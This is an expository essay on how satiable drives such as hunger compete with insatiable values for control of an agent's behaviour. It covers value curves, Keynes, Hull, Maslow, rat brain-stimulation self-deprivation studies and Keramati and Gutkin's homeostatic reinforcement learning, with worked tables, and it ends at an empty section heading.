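# Satiable drives and insatiable values in the competition for an agent's behaviour

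## What satiable drives and insatiable values are

Most agents, whether people, animals or machines, act on several motives at once, and only some of those motives can be satisfied. A meal ends hunger, but the wish to do good never ends because there is always more good to do. Psychologists were writing about how the two kinds of motive combine in one mind well before computers could learn. AI researchers have since taken up the question because they want to know whether a machine with mostly modest goals would behave modestly.

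Suppose a woman with ten million dollars gets hungry like everyone else, but also wants to improve the world and would never consider it good enough. Which of these two motives determines most of what she does?

A woman with $10 million and projects to spend it on leaves her desk at half past twelve because she is hungry. If someone locked her in without food for two days, she would think about little else. Over a year, it is less obvious whether hunger or her projects influence her behaviour more, since shopping, cooking and eating take about two hours a day and her projects take eight. Her projects clearly have the greater influence on how she uses her fortune. If she spends $5,000 a year on food and lives another fifty years, food costs her $250,000, or 2.5 per cent of what she owns, and nearly all the rest can go to her projects. If she had another $10 million, she would not eat twice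 as much.

### Drives, setpoints and deficits

A drive is a motive whose strength depends on how far some internal quantity is from a target level, called the setpoint. The deficit is how far the quantity is below its setpoint. Body temperature is the textbook example. *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point*, a paper on haemoglobin, compares setpoints to the setting on a thermostat and lists blood sodium, glucose and calcium among the other quantities that physiologists explain this way. It also describes a rival "balance point" model, in which nothing fixes the level in advance and the quantity settles where the processes raising and lowering it cancel out. A steady level is therefore weak evidence of a setpoint, since a room with a steady heater and a leaky window also holds a constant temperature without a thermostat.

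A drive differs from a mere preference in that it switches the value of things on and off. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls reports recordings from neurons in monkeys' lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps to control eating. The neurons responded to food, and the monkeys acted to get it, only when the monkeys were hungry, even though the food was the same in both conditions.

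A drive can also respond to a deficit before it occurs. In *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) distinguish the current deficit from a predicted one, which also includes the gains and losses of food that the animal can foresee. They recorded AgRP neurons, a group of hypothalamic cells, in fasted mice and found that activity began to fall when the mice set off towards food, before they had eaten any. If human hunger works similarly, it gives the woman with the fortune a reason not only to have lunch but also to fill the larder and keep some money back for her old age.

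A motive is satiable if, beyond some amount that the agent can attain, more adds nothing. It is insatiable if more always adds something, however little. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates the satiable kind with oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, yet hardly anyone keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters at home. A value is bounded if it has a ceiling, even if nothing can reach it. The marginal value of a thing is how much one more unit of it would add to the total value, given the present amount. Water is worth more to the woman than anything else she buys, but one more glass after dinner is worth almost nothing to her. She has to compare marginal values when she decides where the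 next hour or the next dollar goes.

### Three shapes of value

Much of the confusion about "bounded goals" comes from treating three different value curves as one. The first peaks at a target amount and falls on either side of it. The second rises towards a ceiling without reaching it. The third grows without limit but ever more slowly, as a logarithm does. The table gives a simple formula for each, where *x* is the amount the agent has and "Next" is the marginal value, the change in value from one more unit.

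| Amount *x* | Target: 10 − (*x* − 10)²/10 | Next | Ceiling: 10*x*/(*x* + 10) | Next | Logarithm: ln(1 + *x*) | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.9 | 0 | +0.91 | 0 | +0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.1 | 5.0 | +0.24 | 2.4 | +0.087 |
| 20 | 0 | −2.1 | 6.7 | +0.11 | 3.0 | +0.047 |
| 100 | −800 | −18.1 | 9.1 | +0.0082 | 4.6 | +0.0099 |
| 1,000 | −98,000 | −198.1 | 9.9 | +0.0001 | 6.9 | +0.0010 |

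A drive has the shape of the target curve, which peaks at the setpoint, here 10 units. Beyond that point, more does harm. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, define reward as the fall in a drive, so a meal that rewards a starved animal brings a negative reward to an overfed one. The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas suggests that excess is harmful for most or even all biological objectives (*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, 2025). That seems too strong for some of them. A second canister of oxygen in the cupboard is useless to the diver but not harmful, so its curve would run flat instead of turning down, though the drive would still be satiable.

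The target curve has a maximum but no minimum. Pihlakas's *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* describes goals with squared penalties as "bounded only from above", because the loss keeps growing with distance from the setpoint. There is no worst case for a quantity that can overshoot without limit, though hunger in a real body does have one, since nobody can eat less than nothing.

The ceiling curve is the most confusing, because it is both bounded and insatiable. No amount brings the value to 10, so one more unit always adds something. Numericana, a personal mathematics site, distinguishes a maximum, which at least one case achieves, from an upper limit, which may never be achieved. It adds that the usefulness of money could have either form, levelling off completely above some sum or approaching a limit without reaching it. Calling an agent's goal "bounded" does not specify which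 form is meant, and only an agent with the first has a point at which more money is of no use to it.

The logarithm has no upper limit. Daniel Bernoulli, the eighteenth-century mathematician, brought it into the theory of value to measure the worth of money. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on his scale going from $2 to $4 is worth exactly as much as going from $512 to $1,024. Each doubling adds the same amount of value, however much money a person already has.

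The logarithm grows without limit, but slowly. In every row of the table after the first, it is worth less than the ceiling curve, and it does not pass 10 until the agent has about 22,000 units. The marginal values cross much earlier. At 20 units, the next unit adds more than twice as much on the ceiling curve as on the logarithm, but at 1,000 units it adds ten times as much on the logarithm. An agent with both motives would therefore favour the bounded one while it was poor and the unbounded one once it was rich, with no change in what it values.

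### Agents that learn from reward

Several of the experiments on this question use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward. It learns a policy, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as a mapping from states to actions, or in other words a rule for what to do in each situation. The aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time.

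The program gives later rewards less weight by multiplying each one by a discount factor, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with a factor of 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 at the start if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. With a factor of zero, the program pursues only the immediate reward.

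The choice of discount factor biases the competition between a drive such as hunger and a value such as improving the world. If a step is a day and the factor is 0.99, a reward one year away counts for less than 0.03 of its full value, and a project that produces results in ten years counts for practically nothing, while today's lunch counts in full. The same factor also weakens hunger as a motive for securing next winter's food. Any result from a learning agent about either kind of motive therefore depends partly on how far ahead that agent looks.

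### Two claims and how to judge them

Writers on satiable drives tend to make one or both of two claims. The protection claim is that an agent will keep satisfying a satiable drive, whatever other motives it has. The no-domination claim is that a satiable drive cannot come to control most of the agent's behaviour or resources.

The usual case for protection is that a deficit should come first because each further step into it does more harm than the last, while each further unit of an open-ended value adds less. Pihlakas makes this argument in a research agenda, using squared penalties and logarithmic gains, and expects the penalties to "often strongly dominate". Under the formulas in the table, falling from the setpoint to zero loses 10 points of value, and an agent starting from zero on the logarithmic value would need those 22,000 units to make up the loss. "Often" is the right word, because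 Pihlakas does not propose a fixed rule that drives come first, and the result depends on how heavily the agent weighs each motive.

The argument that a satiable drive won't dominate an agent's behaviour starts from what happens once the drive is met. A hungry animal that has eaten its fill has no further use for food. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* proposes AI systems that work the same way, resting and no longer looking for improvements once all their goals are within their target ranges. This argument gives little reassurance about an agent that can't reach its target ranges, since a person in a famine may spend every waking hour trying to get food.

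Whether either claim is true depends on which of three measures is used. One is priority, meaning which motive the agent serves first when a drive is in deficit and it cannot serve both. Some models of behaviour include a rule for this. *An agent-based exploration of the influence of needs on health protection motivation* (2026), for instance, represents needs as water tanks that slowly drain. A need begins to motivate when its tank falls below a threshold, and the competing need that promises the most satisfaction determines what the person does next.

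Absolute security is how much each motive obtains in its own units, such as calories eaten, degrees of body temperature kept, or lives saved. By this measure, the size of a rival motive does not matter as long as enough is left over.

Share is the fraction of the agent's time, money or actions that goes to each motive. Most talk of one motive "taking over" refers to share, but it is the hardest of the three measures to apply because it is often unclear which motive an action serves. When the woman has lunch with a donor, the hour serves both her hunger and her projects. Even if she did not mind hunger at all, she would have to eat to keep working, so some of what looks like hunger's share belongs to her projects. And if motives act only in the situations that trigger them, as shard theory supposes for learned motives, a motive's share also depends on how often those situations occur.

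The measures can give different results for the same agent. Suppose an agent divides a budget between food, which it values by the target formula above, and a project, which it values by the logarithm. One unit of budget buys one unit of either, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of the two values. Its best strategy is to give each small portion of the budget to whichever use adds more value at that point.

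| Budget | Food | Project | Food's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 90.1 | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 990.0 | 1.0% |

Food has priority, since the agent gives it the first five units before giving any to the project. Food also does well in absolute terms, and comes very close to its setpoint when the budget is large. But its share of the budget falls from 100 per cent to one per cent, even though the way the agent values food and the project does not change from row to row.

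These numbers depend on the weights as well as the shapes. Multiplying the value of the project by 50, with everything else unchanged, reverses the order, so the project takes the first 24 units before food gets any. With a budget of 20, the agent buys no food. With a budget of 1,000, it still buys 9.75 units, nearly the full amount. The formulas leave out the fact that the agent cannot continue the project if it starves, which would matter a great deal with a budget of 20.

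## Drives, needs and unlimited wants, 1930 to 1975

Economists and psychologists studied this question separately. Economists wanted to know what people would do once they could afford everything they needed. Psychologists wanted to know what makes a hungry animal act, and some of them observed hungry rats ignoring food in favour of a reward that hardly ever satiates.

### Keynes on needs that run out

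The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay about life a century ahead, divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of those around them, and relative needs, which they feel only because meeting them makes them feel superior to others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because the level a person has to beat rises as everyone gets richer. He expected people to satisfy their absolute needs much sooner than most of his readers supposed, and then to turn their energy to non-economic purposes.

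Keynes assumed, for the sake of argument, that the average person would be eight times better off after a hundred years. A family that spends 40 per cent of its income on food would then spend 5 per cent on the same food. Growth on that scale secures absolute needs while shrinking their share of the budget. Keynes hoped that much of the gain would go to leisure and suggested a fifteen-hour working week. Full-time workers in rich countries still work more than twice that. This is consistent with his distinction between absolute and relative needs, since people may have spent the gains on relative needs instead.

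A need can, however, be absolute in Keynes's sense without being satiable. The woman with $10 million would want to improve the world even if she had no neighbours to outdo, so her wish is absolute, but she will never finish satisfying it.

### Hull on reward as relief

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull gave the theory of drive reduction its best-known form. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) explained the classical version of the theory before arguing against it. In that version, a lack of food or damage to the body sends massive stimulation into the nervous system, and this stimulation is the drive. It makes the animal more active in general, whether or not the activity is useful, and it combines with the sights and sounds around the animal to select whatever response repaired the same deficit in the past. If the response works again, the stimulation falls. That fall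 is the reward, and it strengthens the connection between these cues and the response. According to the theory, the animal acts because of pain and learns from its relief, and never acts for the sake of pleasure.

If Hull was right, only other drives can compete with a drive for control of behaviour. An animal could come to want something else, such as a token it can exchange for food, only because the token had led to relief before. Open-ended values therefore couldn't displace drives as a group, though any particular drive could still lose to another. When an animal is both hungry and thirsty, what it does depends on its past learning as well as on the size of each deficit, so a starving animal in an unfamiliar place may have no useful response to select.

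The theory also implies that one severe deficit can control everything an animal does, but only until the animal repairs it. An animal with no deficits has no reason to do anything. This makes the woman's projects hard to explain, because a follower of Hull would have to find a deficit that her projects reduce but never eliminate, however much she achieves. Researchers later turned the core of the theory into a formula for reward that a learning program can use.

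### Maslow on needs in order

Abraham Maslow published a very different theory in the same year, in *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943). He refused to take hunger as the model for all motivation because he considered drives with a definite source in the body untypical of human beings. He ordered the basic needs from physiological needs through safety, love and esteem to self-actualization, his term for becoming everything one is capable of becoming. Someone who lacks all of these will want food most. Extreme hunger takes over a person's thoughts and plans, and even changes their idea of a good life. Once they can count on eating, hunger stops motivating them and the next need takes its place.

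On Maslow's account, an unmet basic need comes first however much the person could gain by serving a higher one. A satiable need can dominate behaviour completely, but only while it is unmet, and Maslow thought that true emergencies of hunger were rare in a peaceful society.

Maslow himself weakened the claim. He did not think that people had to satisfy one need fully before they felt the next. Using figures he admitted were arbitrary, he described an average citizen who had satisfied 85 per cent of his physiological needs, 50 per cent of his need for love and 10 per cent of his need for self-actualization. He also allowed exceptions to the order, including martyrs who give up everything for an ideal, and explained that people whose needs were met early in life can bear deprivation later. The martyrs are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Maslow as evidence of protection, because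 in them an open-ended value overrides hunger. The theory has been highly influential but has gathered very limited empirical support, according to an Illinois State University page on Maslow's work.

### A reward without a deficit

Drive reduction was easier to test, and James Olds's experiments gave strong evidence against it. He implanted electrodes in rats' brains and connected them to a pedal, so that each press delivered a shock of up to half a second. When the pedal did nothing, rats still pressed it about 25 times in the first hour because of where it stood in the box, then five times an hour or less. When the shock was rewarding, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. With electrodes at the most effective sites in the brain, the rate reached 7,000 an hour.

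According to the classical theory, a surge of stimulation into the nervous system should punish an animal. Olds reported an early experiment with 76 electrodes scattered through the midbrain and forebrain of rats. Stimulation affected the rats' motivation at 47 of them. The rats avoided it at 11 and sought more of it at 36.

At some sites the current seems to increase hunger, which makes it harder to defend Hull by saying that the current reduces some unidentified drive. At one such site, stimulation raised a rat's eating by almost 50 per cent, and the same rat stimulated itself more than 1,000 times an hour. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every animal that ate in response to the current also worked hard to turn it on. If reward is a fall in drive, it is strange for an animal to seek out something that makes it hungrier.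 Olds allowed that the current might have reduced a conflicting drive or reached two neighbouring systems at once, but he concluded that his results greatly weakened Hull's theory.

Whether rats satiate on brain stimulation depends on where the electrode is. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode further forward, in the septal area, made about 1,000 presses a day whether it had access for one hour or all day. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat constant access for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping.

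Even then, the rats did not always want the reward to be stronger. Stein and Ray gave rats two levers that delivered the same brief train of pulses, but one lever raised the current slightly for next time and the other lowered it. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows that two rats switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within a fairly narrow range for hours. The number of shocks was an insatiable good for many rats, while the strength of each shock had something like a target. Part of the reason may be that strong currents also reach neurons whose activity is unpleasant.

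### Comparing motives on one scale

A rat cannot press levers at opposite ends of a box at the same time, so something has to determine which of its motives controls its behaviour. One proposal is that the brain gives every option a value on a common scale and acts on the highest. In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal later developed a version of this idea from studies of brain stimulation. In his account, the rat's senses identify what is on offer, an internal timer tracks how often and how soon it arrives, and an evaluative system estimates its intensity. That estimate depends on the state of the body, so the same sugar solution can be worth more to a hungry rat. The results combine into one value for each option, and the rat chooses the option with the highest value.

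In an experiment that Shizgal describes, a rat chose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of its brain in two-minute trials. The sugar solution stayed the same while the number of pulses in each burst of stimulation varied. When the bursts contained few pulses, the rat took the sugar almost every time. A rat will therefore pass up brain stimulation when the alternative is worth more to it.

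On a common scale, hunger does not have the priority that Maslow gave it. However urgent the body's need, hunger controls behaviour only when food is worth more than the alternatives. For example, on the target curve used earlier for food, the first small portion adds value at a rate of 2 points per unit, and the rate falls steadily to zero at the setpoint of 10 units. Suppose food competes with a reward that never satiates, so that each unit spent on it adds the same number of points.

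| Value of one unit of the rival | Food the agent takes before turning to the rival |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 units |
| 0.5 | 7.5 units |
| 1 | 5 units |
| 2 or more | none |

These amounts stay the same however large the budget grows. If the rival adds 1 point per unit, the agent will stop at half the food it needs, even with a thousand units to spend. The logarithmic project in the earlier example left a rich agent with almost no reason to economize on food. Wealth protects a drive from a rival only if the rival's marginal value falls as the agent gets more of it, as that project's did.

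How readily rats substitute one reward for another depends on what the rewards are. Green and Rachlin, in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, gave rats two levers with different rewards and varied the number of presses that each required. The rats shifted most readily towards the lever that required fewer presses when both levers gave brain stimulation. They shifted least when one gave food and the other water, since food does not relieve thirst. Stimulation was a much better substitute for food and water than these were for each other. Shizgal suggests that the current produces a signal of value without any information about what the valuable thing is. If so, a rat may be unable to tell that the stimulation it keeps choosing isn't food.

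### Hungry rats at two levers

Olds had compared rats' motivation for food and for brain stimulation indirectly, without making any rat choose between the two. He made rats cross an electrified grid to reach their next three brain stimulations, and raised the current in the grid until they gave up. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation endured far stronger current than rats running for food after 24 hours without eating.

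Two studies published in 1965, both recounted in *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978), gave rats a choice between food and electrical stimulation of the brain. Spies found that rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, but not those with electrodes elsewhere, preferred stimulation to food even during long periods of deprivation. Routtenberg and Lindy reported the same kind of self-starvation in rats that could press freely for either reward. According to Shizgal, rats in such experiments gave up their only chance to eat that day.

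The researchers disagreed about why. Spies suggested the current activated the neurons that normally signal food intake, and so stopped the rats' hunger. Routtenberg and Lindy thought it might suppress eating by changing body temperature and blood glucose and by making the rats more active. Either explanation would be consistent with the protection claim, because a rat that no longer feels hungry has not chosen anything over its hunger.

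Rossi and Stutz designed their experiment to separate these explanations from a plain preference for the current. They used 16 rats that had already learned to press a lever for stimulation. They first trained each rat to press another lever for water, 0.1 millilitres at a time, in a daily 30-minute session, and gave it no water for the other 23½ hours. Once a rat had pressed steadily for at least three days, the experimenters also switched on the stimulation lever on the opposite wall, and for four days the rat could use either. After two weeks of free food and water, they repeated the procedure with food pellets. This time each rat had to hold a stable weight for three days before the choice began, which showed that half an hour was long enough for it to feed itself.

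The experimenters counted a rat as depriving itself if it pressed for food or water at less than half its earlier rate on all four days, with no increase from the first day to the last. Eight of the 16 rats met this test for both food and water, which they "almost totally neglected". The other eight kept eating and drinking at a steady rate. When the experimenters later examined the brains, they found no overlap between the two groups in the position of the electrode.

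| Position of the electrode | Rats | Rats that neglected food and water |
|---|---|---|
| Medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres through the hypothalamus | 7 | 7 |
| Ventral tegmental area, where fibres of the same tract converge | 1 | 1 |
| Around the lateral hypothalamus but outside the tract | 3 | 0 |
| Diagonal band, in the septal region | 3 | 0 |
| Preoptic area | 2 | 0 |

In the most important control, Rossi and Stutz tape-recorded the timing of each rat's self-stimulation during the choice sessions. They later played the recording back through the electrode while only the food or water lever was working, so each rat received the same current in the same pattern without having to press for it. The playback did not reduce their eating, which it should have done if the current had removed hunger or upset digestion. The rats that had neglected food in the choice sessions even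 pressed for it more than they had in the recovery period just before, though no more than at the start of the experiment. In a further test, 30-second bursts of current did not make any rat eat, drink or gnaw. The rats were still hungry, and they acted on their hunger as long as eating did not mean giving up the stimulation lever.

The experiment does not settle why the tract matters. The eight rats that neglected food also pressed much faster for stimulation before they were given a choice, so they probably found it more rewarding. Rossi and Stutz acknowledged that reward strength and electrode position varied together, and that nobody had found a site outside these regions that supported equally high rates of pressing. They favoured the simpler explanation that rats choose the stronger reward, which a common scale would also predict.

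The experiment also did not show how many of the rats would have starved to death, because each choice lasted only four days and the rats then went on to further tests. It does show that four days of mounting hunger were not enough to bring the eight rats back to the food lever. At some electrode sites, hunger may even strengthen the reward that is keeping the animal from eating. Olds found that many rats pressed faster for stimulation when they were hungry, and one rat's rate tripled at one level of current. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems* likewise reports large increases after food deprivation. Hunger may not have had this effect on Rossi and Stutz's rats, because their current did not trigger eating.

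### How much an artificial reward can prove

For half of the rats, hunger and thirst failed on two of the measures set out earlier: the drives did not take priority when they were in deficit, and the rats did not get enough food or water in absolute terms. A satiable drive therefore does not always lead an animal to meet its need. It is harder to say how often anything similar could happen outside a laboratory, in animals without electrodes in their brains.

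Natural rewards generally lose value as an animal consumes them. Shizgal notes that brain stimulation does not lose value in the same way, and that an animal will work for it without prior deprivation. The electrode bypasses the senses and the stomach, and so most of the signals that would make a rat stop. It still acts on some of the brain's natural reward system. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found neurons in monkeys' hypothalamus that responded both to rewarding stimulation and to food when the monkey was hungry. Shizgal also points out that cocaine, heroin and nicotine all increase the rewarding effect of the current. These drugs act on the same system, so people can encounter similar rewards without surgery.

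The rats' choice also depended on how much time they had and how many presses each reward required. They had half an hour a day to eat, and each burst of stimulation took a single press. Valenstein and Beer's rat had all day, and it must have eaten and drunk at some point, since no rat survives 20 days without water. One animal is weak evidence, but it suggests that even an almost insatiable reward can leave room for the drives when time is plentiful. Rats that strongly prefer stimulation to food when both take few presses shift towards food as the number of presses for each reward goes up. A test with one press per reward could not reveal this shift.

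The rats may also have failed to look ahead. Stutz, Rossi and Bowring suggested in 1971 that the current was attractive partly because it arrived immediately. Starvation takes days, so a learner that heavily discounts the future will give it little weight. A rat that understood its situation would have had a reason to eat even if it cared only about stimulation, because it had to stay alive to keep pressing the lever.

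## Hunger as a reward function: homeostatic reinforcement learning, 2006 to 2014

Hull's idea that reward is relief from a deficit does not specify how much reward a particular meal should bring to a particular animal. In reinforcement learning, a designer has to decide beforehand what counts as a reward. Researchers solved both problems by having a program calculate its own reward from the state of a simulated body. Their formula can also be used to predict how hungry an agent will let itself become when something else is more rewarding than eating.

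One forerunner from robotics, *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006), represented a robot's possibly conflicting goals as a set of drives whose priorities could change during the robot's lifetime. According to *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021), each drive ran from 0 for total dissatisfaction to 1 for total satiation, and the priorities gave more weight to resources that were hard to reach. A robot in a dry place would therefore give more weight to water. A drive's protection thus depended partly on a separate mechanism that set priorities. In the model that followed, priorities came instead from the shape of the drive itself.

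### Turning deficits into reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's body as a list of quantities, such as glucose, water and temperature. The list H contains their present levels, and the list H\* contains their setpoints. To find out how badly off the animal is, they take the distance of each quantity from its setpoint, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root of the sum:

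D = (a₁ⁿ + a₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the distances from the setpoints. Keramati and Gutkin call D the drive, but "total drive" is a clearer name because hunger and thirst are also drives. With m = n = 2, the total drive is the straight-line distance between the body's current state and its setpoint, so deficits of 3 and 4 give a total drive of 5.

The reward for an action is D before the action minus D after it. If hunger is the only deficit, n is 4 and m is 2, then D is the square of the deficit. A unit of food that cuts the deficit from 3 to 2 lowers D from 9 to 4, which gives a reward of 5. The next unit gives a reward of 3, and the one after that gives 1 and brings the animal to its setpoint. A fourth unit of the same food takes the animal past its setpoint and gives a reward of −1.

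In earlier models, the reward for food was the animal's level of deprivation multiplied by the amount of food, so doubling the portion always doubled the reward. Keramati and Gutkin predict that reward rises with portion size up to a point and then falls. An animal three units below its setpoint gains most from a portion of three units. A portion of six units, swallowed at once, would take it as far above the setpoint as it had been below, so the reward would be zero.

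### How deficits compete with one another

Keramati and Gutkin set n > m > 1 to reproduce four patterns in animal behaviour. Rats work harder for larger portions of food, and they work harder when they are hungrier. An unrelated deficit makes food less rewarding. For example, thirst weakens a rat's responses for food. Animals also tend to avoid risk, preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average.

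All four follow from the slope of D. Let a be the hunger deficit, and let C be the sum of the n-th powers of all the other deficits, so that D(a) = (aⁿ + C)^(1/m). A portion of k units, small enough not to overshoot the setpoint, earns D(a) − D(a − k). The slope is the amount by which D rises for each extra unit of hunger:

D′(a) = (n/m) · aⁿ⁻¹ · (aⁿ + C)^(1/m − 1)

The slope is positive at any level of hunger, so a larger portion leaves D lower and gives more reward. The slope also increases with hunger. When a rises by one per cent, the slope rises by (n − 1) − n(1 − 1/m) · aⁿ/(aⁿ + C) per cent. The final fraction is at most 1, so this percentage is at least n/m − 1, which is positive if n > m.

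Because the curve gets steeper as the deficit grows, the same portion gives a hungrier animal more reward. For the same reason, each further unit in a portion gives less reward than the one before, which makes the agent avoid risk. At a deficit of 3, one certain unit gives a reward of 5, while a coin toss between two units and nothing gives 8 half the time, for an average of 4.

The effect of thirst on the value of food depends on C. When C rises slightly, the reward for the portion changes at this rate:

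(1/m) · [(aⁿ + C)^(1/m − 1) − ((a − k)ⁿ + C)^(1/m − 1)]

If m is greater than 1, the exponent 1/m − 1 is negative, so raising a larger number to it gives a smaller result. The sum is aⁿ + C before the animal eats and (a − k)ⁿ + C afterwards, so it is larger before the meal. The difference is therefore negative, so thirst makes food less rewarding. If m were 1, the exponent would be zero and neither deficit would affect the reward for relieving the other.

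The table shows the size of the effect for an animal with a hunger deficit of 3, again with n = 4 and m = 2.

| Thirst deficit | Total drive | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 37.1 | 0.9 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 100.4 | 0.3 | 18.9 |

A thirst deficit of 3 cuts the reward for food from 5 to 2.9, and severe thirst makes food nearly worthless. If a unit of food and a unit of water take the same effort to get, the agent always gains more by reducing the larger deficit. The model has no fixed order of needs, unlike Maslow's hierarchy, and a need that usually comes second will come first if the agent neglects it for long enough.

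### A rival outside the formula

Keramati and Gutkin illustrate the effect of one deficit on another by remarking that "one does not play chess, or even search for sex, on an empty stomach". Their formula explains why hunger lowers the reward for water, since both deficits enter the same sum, but it does not cover chess, which no known system in the body regulates. They acknowledge that their theory applies only to rewards tied to a regulatory system, and they leave others, such as social rewards and novelty, to future work. The insatiable wish to improve the world would also fall outside the theory.

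The simplest way to include such a motive is to add a separate reward for it. This reward is not part of Keramati and Gutkin's model, and the numbers below are only an illustration. Suppose that at each step an agent can either eat one unit of food or work, which always gives a reward of w. The agent looks only one step ahead, and its hunger deficit grows by one unit every ten steps, whatever it does. With n = 4, m = 2 and no other deficit, eating at a deficit of a gives a reward of a² − (a − 1)², or 2a − 1, so the agent eats when 2a − 1 is greater than w.

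| Pay for one step of work (w) | Deficit at which the agent eats | Share of steps it spends eating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 6 | 4 | 10% |
| 12 | 7 | 10% |
| 20 | 11 | 10% |

When the pay goes up, the agent skips a few meals while its deficit climbs to the new level, then goes back to eating once every ten steps because it has to replace what its body uses up. From then on it eats as often as before but stays hungrier. Hunger keeps the same share of the agent's behaviour in every row, but it does worse and worse by the measure of absolute security.

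A real body can't survive an unlimited deficit. If a deficit of 10 is fatal, the agent has to eat at 9 or earlier, when one unit of food gives a reward of at most 17. An agent that looks only one step ahead will therefore starve if work gives it a reward of more than 17 a step. Similarly, the eight rats that ignored food for four days in Rossi and Stutz's experiment may have found the current more rewarding than food at any level of hunger they had reached.

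The drive is protected from competing rewards because its slope rises with the deficit, and satiability alone would not protect it. If n equals m and hunger is the only need, the total drive equals the deficit, so each unit of food earns a reward of 1 until the agent reaches its setpoint. The drive is still satiable, but an agent that earns a reward of 2 per step from working will never stop to eat, however hungry it becomes.

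When an agent has two deficits, each can reduce the reward for relieving the other, which also helps a rival source of reward. The agent then neglects both deficits for longer than it would neglect either alone. Suppose work yields a reward of 4 per step. An agent with a hunger deficit of 3 and no thirst will eat, because food yields 5. If it also has a thirst deficit of 3, food and water yield only 2.9 each, so it keeps working until both deficits reach 4, when relieving either one yields about 4.3.

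### Why seeking relief keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for an agent that plans more than one step ahead, maximizing discounted reward is the same as keeping the body as close as possible to its setpoints over time, with deviations in the near future counting more than later ones.

The proof is short. Let γ be the discount factor, D₀ the total drive at the start, and D₁, D₂ and so on the total drive after each step. The rewards are D₀ − D₁, then D₁ − D₂, then D₂ − D₃. Multiplying them by 1, γ, γ² and so on and adding them up gives

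D₀ − D₁ + γD₁ − γD₂ + γ²D₂ − γ²D₃ + …

Every total drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁ appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which together leave −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, the two terms with D₂ leave −(1 − γ)γD₂. The sum is therefore

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the policy with the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint. Laurencon and colleagues prove a continuous-time version, which also covers a body that keeps using up its reserves and so never stays at its setpoint for long.

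For example, an agent might reduce its hunger deficit from 3 to 2, 1 and then 0, earning rewards of 5, 3 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards total 8.51, or 7.66 if the agent waits one step before starting to eat. Without discounting, both paths would total 9. So would a path on which the agent first starved itself to a deficit of 10, because it would later regain all the reward it had lost. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable.

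The same reasoning explains why an animal may act on a drive before it has any deficit, which was a serious problem for the classical theory of drive reduction. Mansfield and Cunningham gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The fall in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

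In the model, warming up in advance is the best policy even though it takes the animal away from its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin's earlier paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), works this out for an animal that shivers when a cue predicts cold. If the cold will lower its temperature by two degrees, the animal does best to warm up by about one degree first, provided the discount factor is close to 1. It is then one degree too warm and later one degree too cold. If drive is the square of the deviation, the total is 2 before discounting, compared with 4 if the animal does nothing and ends up two degrees too cold.

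An animal cannot learn by experience that an extreme deficit is fatal. Keramati and Gutkin therefore tested whether agents with no initial knowledge would stay out of danger while they learned. They started 100,000 simulated agents 30 units from the setpoint, and each could move one unit up or down at a time. Over 1,500 steps the average agent moved to the setpoint, and no agent was ever more than 61 units from it. This is encouraging, but if a deviation of 50 had been fatal, at least one agent would have died while learning. The agents also had no other reward to draw them away from the setpoint.

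### The cold room

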